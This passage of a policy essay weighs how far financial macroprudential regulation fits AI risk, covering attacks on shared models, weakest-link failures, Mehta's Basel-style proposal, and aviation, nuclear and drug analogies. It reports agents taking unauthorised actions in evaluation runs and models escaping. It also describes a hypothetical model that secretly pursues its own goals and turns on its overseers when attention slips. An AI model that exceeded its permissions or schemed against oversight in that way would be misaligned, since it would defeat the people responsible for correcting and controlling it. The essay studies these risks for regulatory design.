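Nagaraj and Lee distinguish accidental failures of AI systems from deliberate attacks. A faulty update that reaches every AI agent at once works like a common shock in finance, so the usual macroprudential reasoning applies. An attack differs from a recession because the attacker studies the system's defences first and chooses the time, target and method, so past frequencies are a much weaker guide to the future. In one of their simulations, attacks occurred in only 3 percent of an agent's sessions but accounted for 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a record of ordinary errors could miss most of the danger.

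Attackers also respond to how many firms share a model. Suppose it costs $10 million to find a way into a model, and the attacker can steal $100,000 from each firm that uses it. An attack on a model used by 50 firms would bring in $5 million and lose money, while an attack on one used by 200 firms would bring in $20 million and make a profit. If those 200 firms divided themselves equally among four unrelated models, each attack would again bring in $5 million, and a criminal interested only in profit would not attack.

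Spreading firms across several models would therefore protect them more against this criminal than against an accident, where it only limits how many firms fail together. It would protect them less against a hostile government that did not care about the cost.

Nagaraj and Lee also find that firms left to themselves spend too little on prevention, because much of the benefit goes to others. The shortfall is larger when trouble at the firm could spread further. The same externality exists in finance, and it supports common rules. But in their model, better detection can push an attacker towards irreversible acts that detection cannot stop, a problem that credit-growth indicators do not have.

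Defending against attacks can cause accidents too, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB* (Seers, 2026) reports concerns that AI will speed up the discovery of security flaws and force firms to patch software faster than they can safely test the patches.

### When one failure is too many

The most serious difficulty for the analogy is that macroprudential policy allows individual firms to fail as long as the financial system remains stable, while Bremmer and Suleyman fear the damage that a single breakout model could do. If they are right, AI safety is a weakest-link problem, in which good behaviour by most developers cannot make up for one developer's failure.

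The two views can call for opposite policies. Suppose there are 20 firms, each with a 1 percent chance of serious failure in a given year. The table shows the chance of disaster for a system that collapses when three or more firms fail and for a system that a single failure can ruin.

| | Firms fail independently | Either all fail or none does |
|---|---|---|
| Three failures cause disaster | 0.1% | 1% |
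| One failure causes disaster | 18.2% | 1% |

If the system can absorb two failures, making the firms fail together raises the risk tenfold, so a supervisor wants them to be different. Diversity protects a banking system in this way, but it offers no protection when one failure is enough to cause disaster, because 20 independent firms create 20 separate chances of one. Having fewer dangerous projects and making each one safer is still a better remedy than having all laboratories share the same faults.

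Average standards don't give much protection either. If 19 of the 20 firms halved their risk to 0.5 percent while the last one's risk rose to 10 percent, the chance of at least one failure would still be 18.2 percent.

Whether AI has a weakest link depends on how much damage one model can do before somebody stops it. Models have already escaped without causing damage on a global scale. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action in ten evaluation runs. These incidents are evidence that an escape need not be catastrophic, but they are weak evidence about more capable models, which might do more harm before anyone noticed.

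Finance has a partial answer in the principle of equal expected damage, on which the Basel Committee based its surcharges. If an AI model's failure could do 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary software failure, the principle would make its acceptable probability 10,000 times smaller. A modest surcharge could not reduce the probability that much, so at this extreme macroprudential reasoning itself leads to prevention, and a regulator would need the power to refuse permission.

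Banking regulators already partly do this with clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in derivatives markets. International standards expect the most important ones to hold enough resources to survive the default of their two largest members at once.

Bremmer and Suleyman call for prevention without gaps in their principles, but they also want their board to react when "dangerous disruptions occur". A government can sensibly do both, but it cannot judge success by both standards, because a regime meant to prevent every crisis has already failed if it has to respond to one.

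Current regulation also falls far short of the no-gaps standard. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. None outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. These gaps matter less while frontier developers work elsewhere, but a developer could move. Adding a few more careful countries will not help much if a single gap is enough for disaster. Otherwise, backup systems, fast repairs and other forms of resilience deserve more attention than Bremmer and Suleyman give them.

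### Which AI risks fit

The analogy is more convincing for some AI risks than for others.

| AI risk | Fit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An outage at a model or cloud provider that many firms use | Good | The harm depends on how many firms share the supplier |
| The same flaw in several developers' models | Good | No single developer can see the pattern |
| AI trading systems that make the same mistake | Good | The harm spreads through prices, and financial regulators already have powers over the firms |
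| Developers who cut corners in a race | Partial | Each puts pressure on the others, but there may be no slump in which to release a buffer |
| Attacks on widely used software | Partial | Shared software spreads the damage, but attackers adapt |
| Bias in a widely used hiring model | Partial | The errors fall on the same people, but supervisors would need discrimination law to define the harm |
| A model that escapes control or helps someone make a pathogen | Poor | One failure may be too many |
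| A government's use of AI to watch its citizens | Poor | The system is working as its owner intends |
| Emissions from data centres | Poor | The harm adds up without any links between firms |

Mehta's proposal covers risks from both ends of this table. In one of his two threat scenarios, laboratories race each other and their systems form feedback loops that outpace regulators. A central body that watches the whole industry suits that problem. In the other scenario, a single model secretly pursues its own goals, gains influence and turns against its overseers when their attention slips. That model would be just as dangerous if the company that built it were the only developer in the world. Mehta would look for early signs with robustness tests and reports to independent experts, which are sensible but essentially microprudential measures.

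The analogy best fits AI within finance. Meng and Chen propose stress tests in which many investors' AI systems receive the same extreme signal, along with checks on how similar the systems are and capital surcharges for models too closely correlated. Their recommendations are conditional on their simplified model. A surcharge is at least practical for banks because they already have to hold capital. Hospitals that all use the same diagnostic model have no comparable requirement that a regulator could increase.

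### The danger of false assurance

Mehta lists four places where his comparison with Basel III breaks down:

- Capability is not a balance-sheet quantity, so it is harder to verify than capital.
- No market constantly reprices the risk that a laboratory poses.
- AI capability changes over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years, so supervisors have less time to think.
- No lender of last resort can step in if the safeguards fail.

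He then raises the strongest objection to his own work, which is that ratios, tiers and buffers might create an appearance of rigour without the conditions that make them work. His metrics are estimates built on other estimates, AI may move too fast for the judgement that Basel assumes, and the American agency he has in mind is currently reluctant to enforce anything. A laboratory's directors might stop asking whether their model was safe once they saw that it had passed the required 1,000 weighted testing hours.

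Mehta replies that he is transferring the function of the Basel tools, not their form. He regards the metrics as provisional instruments that a pilot would calibrate and could prove wrong.

This reply is convincing for some of his tools. A coordinator who notices the same flaw at three laboratories does much the same job as a supervisor who notices that three banks hold the same bond. The reply is less convincing for capital, because testing hours and network restrictions cannot absorb losses.

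The pilot might also fail to test the metrics, because Mehta's exercises measure how well people respond to an emergency. A laboratory could do well in them even if its ECAR score were unrelated to how much damage its model could do. To test the score, researchers would have to check whether models with higher scores went on to cause more serious incidents, which could take years.

Bank ratios have also given false assurance, as the 2009 stress test showed, but the Treasury could offer money to the banks that fell short. AI regulators have no such backstop, so they should present any score as a range, as Mehta does for autonomy and reach in his Model X example, and should not treat a passing score as proof of safety.

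### What other analogies would capture

Bremmer and Suleyman criticise people who try to force AI into existing frameworks, but others could fairly make the same criticism of technoprudentialism. They reject comparisons with nuclear weapons and with aircraft, whose worst failures are individual accidents. Each of these comparisons still captures something that the comparison with banking misses.

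Aviation regulators certify a design before it carries passengers, and independent investigators publish the causes of crashes. When a crash reveals a design fault, regulators can ground every aircraft of that type, as they did with the 737 MAX. Aviation regulation is a good template for handling correlated faults in AI, because every copy of an AI model has the same weaknesses. It works only if accidents are small enough to learn from and the regulator can find every copy.

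Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of fissile material, which can be measured in a way that AI capability cannot. They also treat the diversion of even one bomb's worth as unacceptable, so their work is a better model for a weakest-link problem than banking regulation is. The nearest AI equivalent is an inventory of advanced chips, but model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied.

Drug regulation comes closest to Bremmer and Suleyman's demand that developers prove their systems safe. A company tests a drug on a few people, then on larger groups, and needs approval before selling it. Regulators keep watching for side effects afterwards. A staged release of an AI model could follow the same pattern, but unlike a drug, a model can gain new abilities after release, such as when someone connects it to the internet.

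An AI model could pass its certification, run only on registered chips and do well in every trial, and every bank in a country might then choose it to screen payments. None of these three checks would require anyone to find out how many banks had chosen it.
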